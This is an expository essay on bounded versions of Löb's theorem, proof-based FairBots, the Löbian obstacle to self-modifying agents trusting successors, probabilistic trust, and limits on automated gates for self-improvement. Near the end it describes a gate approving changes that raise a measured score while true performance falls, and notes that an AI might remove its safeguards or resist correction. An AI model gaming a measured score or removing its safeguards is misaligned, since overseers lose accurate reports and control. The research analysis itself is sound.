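Critch's theorem is about a family of statements p(k), one for each k:

If PA proves "for all k, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k)", then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves "for all k > k̂, p(k)".

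For an agent, k is a setting in its code, p(k) is a statement about what the agent does with that setting, and f(k) is the length of proof it can find. The result holds when k is above the threshold k̂. f must be computable and grow fast enough that, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of V(c · lg k). If V(k) is a constant multiple of k, f only has to outgrow lg k, so f(k) = k is more than enough.

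The proof follows Löb's but needs two more limits, g(k) and h(k), that lie between lg k and f(k). Suppose that verifying a proof takes ten times its length and that f(k) = k. Then the following limits work:

| Quantity | Purpose | Value at k = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| g(k) = √k | limit inside the self-referential sentence | 10⁶ |
| V(g(k)) = 10√k | cost of verifying a proof of that length | 10⁷ |
| h(k) = k^(3/4) | room for this verification | 10⁹ |
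| f(k) = k | the agent's own limit | 10¹² |

1. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ such that PA proves, for all k, ψ(k) ↔ (□[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k)).
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. PA can verify that proof in V(g(k)) characters, which is less than h(k) once k is large.
3. The proof of ψ(k) and its verification combine into a proof of p(k). Its length is at most g(k) + h(k) plus a multiple of lg k, which is less than f(k) for large k. So □[f(k)] p(k) holds, and the theorem's hypothesis gives p(k).
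4. PA has now proved □[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k. By the equivalence in step 1, it has proved ψ(k) for all large k.
5. The proof in step 4 has some fixed length N. For a particular k, ψ(k) therefore has a proof of about 2N + lg k characters, which is less than g(k) for large k. So □[g(k)] ψ(k) holds.
6. Steps 4 and 5 give p(k).

Step 5 works because the limit g(k) grows much faster than the length of the proof that must fit within it. At k = 10¹², the proof fits if N is less than about half a million characters.

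Steps 2 to 5 take place inside PA, so PA must also be able to *prove* that one limit eventually stays above another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this "internal domination" for a specific proof system and coding as one of the things still to be established.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalises a bounded Löb theorem and points out that it depends on the system being able to verify its own proofs with a bounded amount of work, and to prove that it can. This work can grow polynomially with the length of the proof, because the argument verifies only proofs whose length is at most some power of lg k. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, for example, lg k is about 332, and even its sixth power is only about 10¹⁵.

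### Bounded FairBots

A bounded FairBot searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent cooperates. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Let p(k) be the statement that this program cooperates with its own copy. PA can prove from the code that □[k] p(k) → p(k) for all k, so the theorem applies with f(k) = k. Two copies cooperate whenever k is above the threshold k̂. If k is too small for any relevant proof to fit, they defect.

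Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists the question, and none of them got it right at first. They either expected each program to wait for the other until both searches ran out, or gave a bad argument for cooperation, such as that it would be better for both programs.

Two programs may also have different limits, say m and n. If n is very large, a proof about the second program may exceed the first program's limit, since even writing n takes lg n characters. Critch therefore gives each program an extra allowance G(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its opponent's code. That code must contain the opponent's limit, so the allowance grows with the limit.

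Critch proved that two such programs cooperate once m and n are both large enough, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof within its extended limit. The programs may be in different languages. The allowance must satisfy G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f again has to grow fast enough for the theorem but now more slowly than k. If V(k) is a constant multiple of k, f(k) = (lg k)² works. Then G(ℓ) has to exceed 6ℓ², which is 6 million characters for an opponent whose code is 1,000 characters long.

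Critch argues that no program can defect against FairBot and still have it cooperate, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent does. This answers a possible objection about two bounded FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Since neither printout can affect the other, either program might seem to do better by printing "defect".

### What the search costs

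The theorem guarantees that a short enough proof exists, but finding it by exhaustive search takes exponential time. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ texts of 100 characters, and an interesting proof about two programs would be much longer than that. A program that tries short texts first can stop when it finds a proof. Against DefectBot there is no proof to find, so the program has to check every text of up to k characters before it defects.

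The threshold k̂ is also unknown for any realistic system. *Math for AI safety* poses the general problem of bounding the length of the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion, given the length of a proof of its hypothesis. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would let us calculate how much proof search is enough, whereas the current argument shows only that some finite amount is. As a first computation, *Math for AI safety* suggests running a bounded search in a weak proof system for two given agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

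Payor has sketched a bounded version of his own lemma, in the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*. Suppose there is a short proof that X is equivalent to

□[long](□[short] X → X).

He thought that X would then have a proof of medium length. He had not written out the length calculations, so this is a conjecture. The proof of the unbounded lemma gives some reason for optimism because it never uses □X → □□X. The long limit would have to leave room for both a proof of X with a few lines added and the proof of □[short] X → X.

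Payor also sketched a program that searches through longer and longer proofs, up to length k. At each length i, it looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates if the program's own cooperation has a proof of length i + C. The constant C is meant to cover the extra steps needed to show that the program cooperates once it has found a proof of length i. Payor believed that two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough. But he was unhappy with the assumption that the opponent can always prove the program's cooperation, and thought a weaker assumption would allow cooperation in more cases.

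### Searching for two proofs at once

A bounded FairBot defects when its proof search runs out, even if it has found no reason to defect. In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (November 2026), transhumanist_atom_understander objected to this "otherwise" branch because it forces the programmer to choose a maximum proof length at which to give up. The proposed alternative was to search for proofs of "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time and act on whichever is found first.

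The author also disliked that the unbounded agents cooperate if PA is inconsistent, which is why PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. With a simultaneous search, the action would instead depend on the order of the proofs.

The November attempt did not achieve that. Its program cooperates exactly when it finds a proof of □B before any proof of A, where A is the statement that the program itself cooperates and B is again the statement that the opponent cooperates. If it finds a proof of A first, it defects.

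Defecting upon proving that you cooperate resembles the chicken rule, and here too the condition is never met if PA is consistent:

1. Suppose the search finds a proof of A before any proof of □B.
2. By the definition of A, A is then false.
3. PA can confirm this by going through the proofs up to that point, so it proves not-A.
4. PA has now proved both A and not-A, so it is inconsistent.

If PA is consistent, the program therefore either finds a proof of □B and cooperates, or runs forever. It cooperates in exactly the same cases as the agent A ↔ □□B, a known relative of FairBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot and with its own copy, but against DefectBot it runs forever, neither cooperating nor defecting. Vivek Hebbar had predicted that the new approach would just reproduce the old programs, and the author reported the attempt as a dead end that supported this view.

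The program looks for a proof of □B rather than B because, against an exact copy, looking for a proof of B would require a proof of A that comes before every proof of A, which is impossible. With the box, it needs a proof that *A is provable* to come before any proof of A. PA proves that this surprising order occurs, by a construction that Dick de Jongh and Franco Montagna call Parikh's trick.

On 3 December 2026, transhumanist_atom_understander published a program that can return either answer. Its two conditions are:

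- "I should cooperate": there is a proof that you cooperate.
- "I should defect": a proof that you defect comes before any proof that I defect.

Here "defect" means that the program returns that answer, so running forever doesn't count. Against DefectBot, a short proof shows that the opponent defects. PA can prove, by checking each earlier proof, that none of them shows the program itself defecting. The search therefore finds a proof of the second condition, and the program defects. The program doesn't need a maximum proof length at which to give up.

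The program also cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does. For the match between two copies of the program, Claude found the lemma that they cooperate if PA is consistent and proves that their cooperation is provable. A program that cooperates does so after finitely many steps, so its cooperation is also provable. Löb's theorem then completes the proof that the two copies cooperate.

The author had no rationale for the two conditions and wondered why one needed an extra box and the other a comparison of proofs. Without a rationale, it is hard to know how to write such conditions for a different game. The construction also doesn't reduce the computation needed, because the program still goes through the proofs of PA one by one.

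### Building the proof directly

The proof that two programs need in order to cooperate is known in advance, so they could try to write it down instead of searching for it. *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time* (Vladimir Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2026) describes a way to do this. In the post's disclosures, Slepnev credits the key idea for the proof to Sonnet, one of Anthropic's AI models.

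If the two programs are identical, each has to prove that a program with its own code cooperates. Slepnev reduces this to a simpler task, in which a program called Program has to return a proof of the sentence P, "Program returns a valid proof of P".

The difficulty is that this proof has to account for all the steps that went into constructing it. A program can print its own code, but it can't print a record of its own run, because printing one instruction takes more than one instruction and the record would never catch up. Slepnev gets around this with two helper programs, Helper and VerifyHelper, and two more sentences, which refer to each other:

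- H: "If VH is true, then so is P."
- VH: "Helper returns a valid proof of H."

Program has three things to do:

1. Run Helper, which returns a proof of H.
2. Run VerifyHelper, which returns a proof of VH.
3. Combine the two by modus ponens into a proof of P, and return it.

VerifyHelper runs Helper in an emulator, records every step, and runs a proof checker on Helper's output. This record, written out as a proof, shows that Helper returned a valid proof of H.

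Helper never receives that record. Like a quine, it fills in a template with the code of the programs involved to produce a two-part proof of H. The first part shows that if Helper returns a valid proof of H, then VerifyHelper returns a valid proof of VH. This part relies on general proofs, stored in Helper, that the emulator and the proof checker work correctly on every input. The second part shows that combining proofs of H and VH gives a proof of P.

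The proof doesn't have to fit inside itself because these general proofs are much shorter than the step-by-step record of Helper's run, which is the longest part of the final proof. A short argument inside the proof of H justifies the code that writes this record. Helper can establish VerifyHelper's output in the same way that someone who has proved that long multiplication always works can be sure a particular multiplication is right without going through its digits.

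H has the same form as Ψ, the sentence in Löb's proof that is equivalent to □Ψ → X. The construction carries out that proof as a computation, in which VerifyHelper turns a proof of H into a proof that H has been proved. Slepnev admitted that this felt like getting something for nothing, much as Löb's theorem does.

The same method can prove that a program returns its proof within a certain polynomial time, if the time used is also tracked at each step. So in principle, two agents could cooperate even when both have time limits and know it. Slepnev expected the program to run fast but did not write it.

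However, direct construction is sensitive to small changes in code, even those that don't affect what the program does. Renaming a variable in one program could break a template written for the old version. CliqueBot has the same weakness but is far simpler for identical copies, so direct construction is worth using only if it also works for programs that differ. Slepnev suggests that agents could publish partial proofs about themselves for others to build on, which would shift the work of explaining an unusual program to whoever wrote it.

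| Approach | Cost | If someone rewrites the opponent's code | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded exhaustive search | exponential in the length of the proof | still cooperates, if the limits are large enough | a general theorem, with no explicit threshold |
| Simultaneous search | no time limit, and may run forever | conditions depend on proofs about actions, not on the code's wording | three matches worked out, with conditions found by brute force |
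| Direct construction | polynomial | may fail after a harmless change | an algorithm, not yet implemented |

Slepnev is not too worried about the sensitivity, because he sees a more modest role for such proofs. Agents would first negotiate a joint strategy, which he expects to be a fuzzy process, and then use the proof as a "handshake" to confirm that everyone will follow it. By then they know exactly what to prove and can help each other prove it. A program that meets a stranger's code without any negotiation has no such help, and its only general guarantee still comes from an exhaustive search that would take far too long to run.

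## Can the agent trust its own reasoning?

An agent that replaces its own program with a faster one is also dealing with another agent whose code it can read. It would like to check the new program once and then let it make the decisions. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied when an agent that acts only on proofs will approve the construction of agents much like itself. They called such agents "tiling" because the same design repeats from one generation to the next. The main difficulty they found is the Löbian obstacle.

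### What the old program has to prove

Suppose a window program can install a faster replacement that also reads the outdoor temperature. The new program follows the direct version of the specification, so it opens the window if PA proves that opening it cools the room, and otherwise keeps it shut. The old program will install the new one only if PA proves that the room cools whenever the new program opens the window.

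Let A′ be the statement that the new program opens the window, and B the statement that the room cools. The old program has to prove A′ → B for every outdoor temperature. Suppose the room is at 26°C. If it is 20°C outside, opening the window cools the room, so A′ → B is a theorem. If it is 32°C outside, the room can't cool, so B is false and A′ → B is equivalent to ¬A′. The old program then has to prove that the new one will keep the window shut.

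PA cannot prove this, because ¬A′ is equivalent to the consistency of PA when the goal is impossible. The old program can't rule out that the new program will prove a falsehood on a hot day and open the window, so it does not install it.

The same thing happens with any goal. The direct version is equivalent to A′ ↔ □B, so A′ → B is equivalent to □B → B. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves B. The old program can therefore verify the new one only when PA already proves that the goal will be reached, which defeats the purpose of delegating.

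*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that approving one action is easier than delegating to a second agent, because the agent can look at the proof for that action. To delegate, it has to affirm in advance every judgement the second agent might make. It can't rely on predicting those judgements, since an agent that could do so would hardly need the second agent. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this limit on prediction a condition on any theory of trust, called the "Vingean principle".

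An agent that never rewrites its code has the same problem when it plans to decide something tomorrow, because tomorrow's agent is a successor that uses the same system.

### Successors with weaker systems

PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so an old program that reasons in PA+1 can prove that a new program reasoning in PA keeps the window shut at 32°C. It can't prove this about a new program that also reasons in PA+1, so it can only have a successor that uses a weaker system.

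| Program | Reasons in | Strongest system in the series it can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| first | PA+3 | PA+2 |
| second | PA+2 | PA+1 |
| third | PA+1 | PA |
| fourth | PA | none |

After three replacements, the chain reaches PA. The fourth program could still approve a successor that uses only a fixed, finite set of PA's axioms, because PA proves each such set consistent. That successor's own successor would have to be even weaker, and so on.

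A higher starting point does not help for long. If the first program uses PA+1000 and a new version replaces it every day, the chain reaches PA in less than three years. We could also start with the system that contains the axioms of PA+n for every n. It proves the consistency of each PA+n but not its own, so its first successor must use PA+n for some particular n, and the chain then descends to PA as before.

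Consistency is enough in the window example because a single calculation can show that the room won't cool. With more complicated goals, the old program may need □X → X for many statements X. We can add all of these to PA as axioms, then do the same for the resulting system, and so on, but each program in the chain still needs a successor with a weaker system.

### Changing the system or the test

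*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* already contains two ways to avoid the descent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes them as infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if their environment is a causal graph with a specific structure. The agent must be able to prove that its environment has certain convenient properties.

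*Paradoxes of rational agency* adds a predicate to arithmetic for what an agent may *assert*, rather than what is true. This lets one agent accept another's judgement that a particular action is justified. But the problem is much harder if the second agent acts on its own. For a machine that rewrites itself, keeping to the easier case could mean preventing it from changing part of its code.

A simpler idea is for the old program to check only that the new one acts on proofs in PA and demands the same of its own successors. PA can verify this from the code. But PA still can't verify that the new program keeps the window shut at 32°C, so the old program would have to value following the rule for its own sake, whether or not that cools the room. The whole line of successors would also be limited to PA, even if one of them found a better system.

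### Checking proofs one at a time

In *Provability of Consistency* (November 2026), the logician Sergei Artemov argues that systems like PA can verify their own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but disputes the usual conclusion from it. The formula ¬□⊥ covers every "number" in every model of PA, including non-standard ones, which are larger than all of 0, 1, 2, ... and therefore don't code any real proof. Artemov replaces the formula with an infinite series of statements, one for each ordinary number n, of the form "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

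PA proves every statement in the series. It also proves that one procedure supplies all these proofs:

1. Given a derivation in PA, find a limit on the complexity of the formulas in it.
2. PA can't define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to that limit.
3. Show that the axioms in the derivation are true in this sense and that each step preserves truth.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, the derivation doesn't end with it.

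Artemov calls the procedure, together with the proof that it always works, a selector proof. He thinks such proofs remove a supposed barrier to AI that verifies itself.

They are less useful to an agent that wants to delegate. PA proves that for every n, it is provable that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. To conclude that no n codes such a proof, PA would also have to prove □X → X for these statements, which it cannot do. Bounded agents had the same gap, since PA proves □[k] X → X for each particular k but not □X → X.

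For each particular n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of X, then X". So if the new program supplies a proof of X with code n, the old one can check it and rely on X. But the old program has to decide whether to install the new one before it has any of these proofs.

Artemov also mentions a much simpler selector proof in order to exclude it. Given n, the selector checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. It writes out the check if n doesn't, and derives the required statement from the contradiction if n does. This would work just as well for an inconsistent system, so the formal result by itself is no evidence of consistency. Artemov therefore also requires a convincing informal argument, such as the one about truth above. An agent that acts only on formal proofs cannot judge whether an argument meets this requirement, although people can. Even with selector proofs, PA cannot establish the consistency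 of PA+1 or anything stronger.

### Logics of belief without Löb's theorem

Another option is to give up one of the three rules for □. Philosophers and game theorists use logics in which □X means that an agent knows or believes X. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, examined what happens to these logics if agents can also reason about self-referential sentences, as people can.

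Rules 1 and 2 hold in all these logics. Rule 3 here means that an agent that believes X also believes that it believes X, which is called positive introspection. If rule 3 also holds, Löb's theorem follows. Suppose the logic also requires beliefs to be consistent, which is written ¬□⊥ and is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. The agent believes this by rule 1, so by Löb's theorem it believes ⊥, which violates the requirement.

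| Logic | Used for | Assumptions that conflict |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | knowledge | knowledge is true; agents know what they don't know |
| Hintikka's S4 | knowledge | knowledge is true; positive introspection |
| KD45 | belief | beliefs are consistent; positive introspection |
| Kraus and Lehmann | both | the same conflicts as in S5 and KD45 |

(In S5, positive introspection follows from the two assumptions listed.)

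Ahrenbach proposed two "Löb-safe" logics. Both drop positive introspection and negative introspection (the principle that agents know what they don't know), but keep the principles that knowledge is true, that beliefs are consistent and that whatever is known is believed. In the stronger logic, an agent may believe X only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know X. In the weaker one, it may believe X only if it doesn't *know* that it fails to know X.

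Giving up introspection is not enough to make the knowledge half of these logics consistent. Here KX means "the agent knows X", and L is a sentence equivalent to ¬KL.

1. Suppose KL. Knowledge is true, so L holds, and therefore ¬KL.
2. This contradicts the supposition, so ¬KL is a theorem, and so is L.
3. By rule 1, KL is a theorem as well, which is a contradiction.

This is the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. It uses only rule 1 and the principle that whatever is known is true, and both of Ahrenbach's logics include these. If the language of these logics contains L, the logics are inconsistent, even though the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails in them. The argument does not apply to belief, since beliefs can be false.

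Ahrenbach left open whether agents with Löb-safe beliefs would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Payor's lemma partly answers this question. Its proof uses only rules 1 and 2, so the lemma holds for these agents' beliefs. If each agent cooperates once everyone believes the group is trustworthy (in the sense used for Critch's groups), it is a theorem that they all cooperate.

### Is the obstacle a confusion?

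Some people deny that there is an obstacle. They argue that any agent that acts on its proofs must already believe that its system, L, is sound. This belief connects the symbols of L with the world, so it isn't a statement that L could prove or fail to prove. It applies to every proof in L, whoever found it, so the agent can rely on a subordinate's proofs exactly as it relies on its own.

Demski replied that this only moves the problem. Let L′ be L plus the added belief that L is sound. An agent that reasons in L′ trusts agents that use L, but it can't trust agents that share its belief in L, including itself, because they use L′. If the added belief were instead that both L and the belief itself are sound, Löb's theorem would make L′ inconsistent.

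The defender answered that the subordinate's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in L. This is true of a subordinate that only proves theorems, such as a calculator or a proof assistant. But a successor that also has to decide whether to trust the next successor needs the belief too, which again requires L′ to trust L, the first step of the descending chain. Demski also complained that the argument never described an agent that would behave differently. An agent with the same code makes the same decisions however we interpret Löb's theorem.

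### Trust under uncertainty

People rarely prove that their judgement is sound. They think it is probably good, and the difference matters because Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing this in 2013.

Let □X now mean that the agent's probability for X is above 0.9, and let X be "it will rain tomorrow". Suppose the agent gives rain a probability of 0.05 and is 99% sure that its probability for rain is not above 0.9. □X → X is false only if □X is true and it doesn't rain, so the agent gives □X → X a probability of at least 0.99. Then □(□X → X) is true and □X is false, which contradicts the internal form of Löb's theorem.

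In this example the agent trusts its confidence in rain mainly because it knows it isn't confident of rain. A better test is whether it trusts a successor. Suppose the agent will make a new forecast tomorrow morning after seeing a satellite image. On 10% of mornings the new forecast gives rain a probability above 0.9, and it then rains 95% of the time. On the other mornings it rains 2% of the time. The probability that tomorrow's forecast is confident and wrong is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so today's agent is 99.5% sure that if tomorrow's agent is confident of rain, it will rain. But its own probability for rain is only 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.113. The agent can therefore trust a successor's judgement without already sharing its conclusion, which an agent using PA could not do.

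Löb's proof fails at rule 2, □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). In a lottery with tickets numbered 1 to 100, let X be "the winning number is above 9" and Y be "the winning number is above 18". X has probability 0.91. X → Y is false only for the numbers 10 to 18, so it also has probability 0.91. Both probabilities are above 0.9, but the probability of Y is only 0.82. Löb's proof applies rule 2 several times, and each application can lower the probability further.

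This removes the obstacle, but it also removes the guarantee that made two FairBots cooperate.

### Payor's lemma with probabilities

Payor's lemma needs much less than rule 2. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Demski fixed a threshold c between 0 and 1, let □X mean p(X) > c, and assumed two things:

- If ⊢ X, then ⊢ p(X) = 1.
- If ⊢ X → Y, then ⊢ p(X) ≤ p(Y).

The first gives rule 1. The second gives a weaker version of rule 2, in which □X → □Y follows only if X → Y is a theorem. The lottery example doesn't contradict this version, because X → Y was only likely there. Payor's proof applies rule 2 to only one implication, X → (□X → X), which is a theorem of logic. So the proof still establishes that if ⊢ □(□X → X) → X, then ⊢ X.

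Demski was unsure whether the assumptions are consistent once we add the ordinary laws of probability, since the language can then express sentences about their own probabilities. We can show that they are consistent with a sequence of models, much like the worlds in the earlier tables. The first model can assign any probabilities. Each later model gives probability 1 to the sentences that were true in the previous model and 0 to all others. The laws of probability hold in every model after the first. A proof uses the two assumptions only finitely many times, so every theorem is true in all models from some point on. Since 0 = 1 is false in every model, it is not a theorem. However, every probability after the first model is 0 or 1, so the models don't show that the assumptions suit an agent that is uncertain.

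In November 2023, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* tried to derive the lemma in a logic that Paul Christiano and colleagues had shown to be consistent. In that logic, an agent knows its own probabilities to any precision, but not exactly. If P(X) lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does.

The derivation assumed that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. A commenter objected that this is false and gave as a counterexample a sentence L that is equivalent to P(L) < 1. If P(L) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore certain of L, which contradicts P(L) < 1. So P(L) = 1, and L is false.

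Much of the result still holds if we replace "provable" with "has probability 1" throughout. Let Y be □X → X, and suppose the agent is certain that □Y → X.

1. If P(Y) > c, the agent is certain of □Y, and therefore of X.
2. If P(Y) < c, then P(X) < c too, because X implies Y. The agent is then certain that □X is false, which makes it certain of Y. This contradicts P(Y) < c.

The only remaining case is P(Y) = c. But we can now conclude only that the agent is certain of X, and L shows that such an agent can be certain of something false.

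The post applied the lemma to groups whose members have different thresholds. The members cooperate when the evidence for cooperation exceeds every member's threshold. The probabilities are uncomputable, so this is an ideal model that can't be run as a program. The author later added a note that the post's framing was "somewhat confused and should not be taken literally", but stood by some of its core intuitions.

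Another commenter considered unreliable agents. Suppose each of three agents cooperates with a probability above 0.9 once its condition is met. The chance that at least one fails is then below 0.3, so all three cooperate with a probability above 0.7. If their conditions require only that level of confidence that the group will cooperate, the lemma still applies. It establishes that the agents *assign* a probability above 0.7 to cooperation. Whether they do cooperate depends on how accurate their estimates are.

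When Demski returned to the subject in November 2025, he still lacked a general decision procedure like the one in which an agent compares the outcomes it can prove for each action. A similar procedure based on Payor's lemma would give closely related results in PA, but only because of Löb's theorem. That connection no longer holds with probabilities, and Demski wasn't sure what the procedure should be, or whether the analogy was the right place to start.

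### Trust without a proof of soundness

Demski and colleagues took a different approach, using agents that maximise expected payoff. An earlier agent trusts a later one if it does not prefer to modify the later agent. Suppose the later agent will choose between options worth 3 and 7, and the earlier agent can fix that choice in advance. The earlier agent gains nothing by interfering if it expects the later choice to be worth 7, but it will interfere if it thinks the later agent may choose the worse option and so expects only 6.

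Their main theorem gives conditions under which an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent uses an early form of updateless decision theory that evaluates one action at a time. It knows which rule its later self will follow, but not which action that self will take, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle. The conditions are strong:

- Each self-modification changes only one other choice.
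- Fixing a choice in advance is worth exactly as much as making it freely.
- The agent expects its separate choices to fit together.
- The agent values its later choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best option.

The third condition can fail in a simple game. The agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, learns that this is the second round and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red in the other round, it presses red in this one too, and would do better to modify itself. The authors consider the last condition too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

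So the agent no longer has to prove that its reasoning is sound, but the theorem assumes that the agent values its own reasoning correctly. The paper describes its results as mathematical sketches and acknowledges that such theorems are far from giving practical advice. Reasoning under uncertainty doesn't remove every kind of misplaced distrust, since the probabilistic agent in Troll Bridge still refused to cross.

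### Does this matter for AI as people build it?

Demski and colleagues argue that an AI system that can change its own code, or influence the people who maintain it, must start with good safeguards and have no motive to remove them. They think the same theory could help explain when people are justified in trusting an AI system and when the system would let people correct it.

An older argument is that small risks add up over many changes. If a system modifies itself a billion times, and each change has a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining its goals, the chance that all the changes are harmless is only about 37%. To raise it to 99%, the risk per change has to be about one in a hundred billion. Some researchers doubted that ordinary reasoning could justify such confidence, and saw formal proof as the only known way to get it.

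Critics replied that software engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs, although no method works for every program. A system could demand a safety proof with each modification, they argued, and rejecting a few safe changes would do little harm. Defenders answered that their work starts with such a system, which can't prove in general that changes approved in this way will be safe. This is a separate problem from some safe changes lacking proofs. It arises for a system that may rewrite everything, including its standard of proof, but not if the part that approves changes stays fixed and people vouch for it from outside.

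Nobody built today's leading AI models as agents that search for proofs in PA. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (September 2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that nobody had to build self-reference into them either. He wrote that models learned to discuss themselves, and Gödel's theorem, through the same training that taught them to discuss plate tectonics, although many readers of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had expected self-reference to be the secret of intelligence. He added that the most famous uses of self-reference in logic were to prove that something is impossible.

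The first commenter partly disagreed, because other models supervise the training, which is a limited kind of introspection from outside. The commenter also thought it was hard to tell whether a model is introspecting or making up a plausible account, and suspected that the same is true of people.

Aaronson's observation is good evidence that nobody needs a theory of self-reference to build a capable AI. It is little evidence about whether such an AI could justify trusting its successor, since an AI can discuss itself without being right about itself. Löb's theorem also doesn't require anyone to build in self-reference. PA has no axioms about proofs, but it has self-referential sentences because it can describe calculations. Aaronson makes the same point about set theory.

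But the theorem depends on the three rules, and a language model's judgements need not obey them. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) concludes from Löb's theorem that unrestricted self-verification cannot be achieved, but its proof is about formal theories and applies to a model only as far as the model reasons like a formal theory. A model's confidence in its own work is more like the weather forecast, which is judged by how often it is right. The theory of programs that read each other's code may become relevant sooner. *Math for AI safety* describes it as a natural model for AI agents, now that they are beginning to transact with one another.

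Some AI systems already propose changes to their own code or prompts, and a gate (an automated test or reviewer) decides whether to accept them. Moser, Frolov and colleagues proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that if programs may run for any length of time, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. If such a gate existed, one could write a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision would be wrong. Randomizing the gate doesn't help, because a gate that errs at most a third of the time could be turned into one that never errs.

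A gate can avoid accepting bad changes by requiring a proof that each one is an improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a "Gödel machine". Moser and colleagues showed that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. This limit holds even if we assume the proof system is sound, whereas the Löbian obstacle is that the machine can't prove that soundness itself.

With limits on running time and on the number of candidates, a gate can reliably find changes that raise the *measured* score. But even a perfect gate of this sort can approve a series of changes that makes the system worse. In their example, a test with a time limit measures performance on a set of tasks, and each new version solves one more task quickly but fails one more task completely. With ten tasks, some of the versions are:

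| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every change because the measured score rises each time, even though the true score falls from 10 to 5. No program in this series refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.
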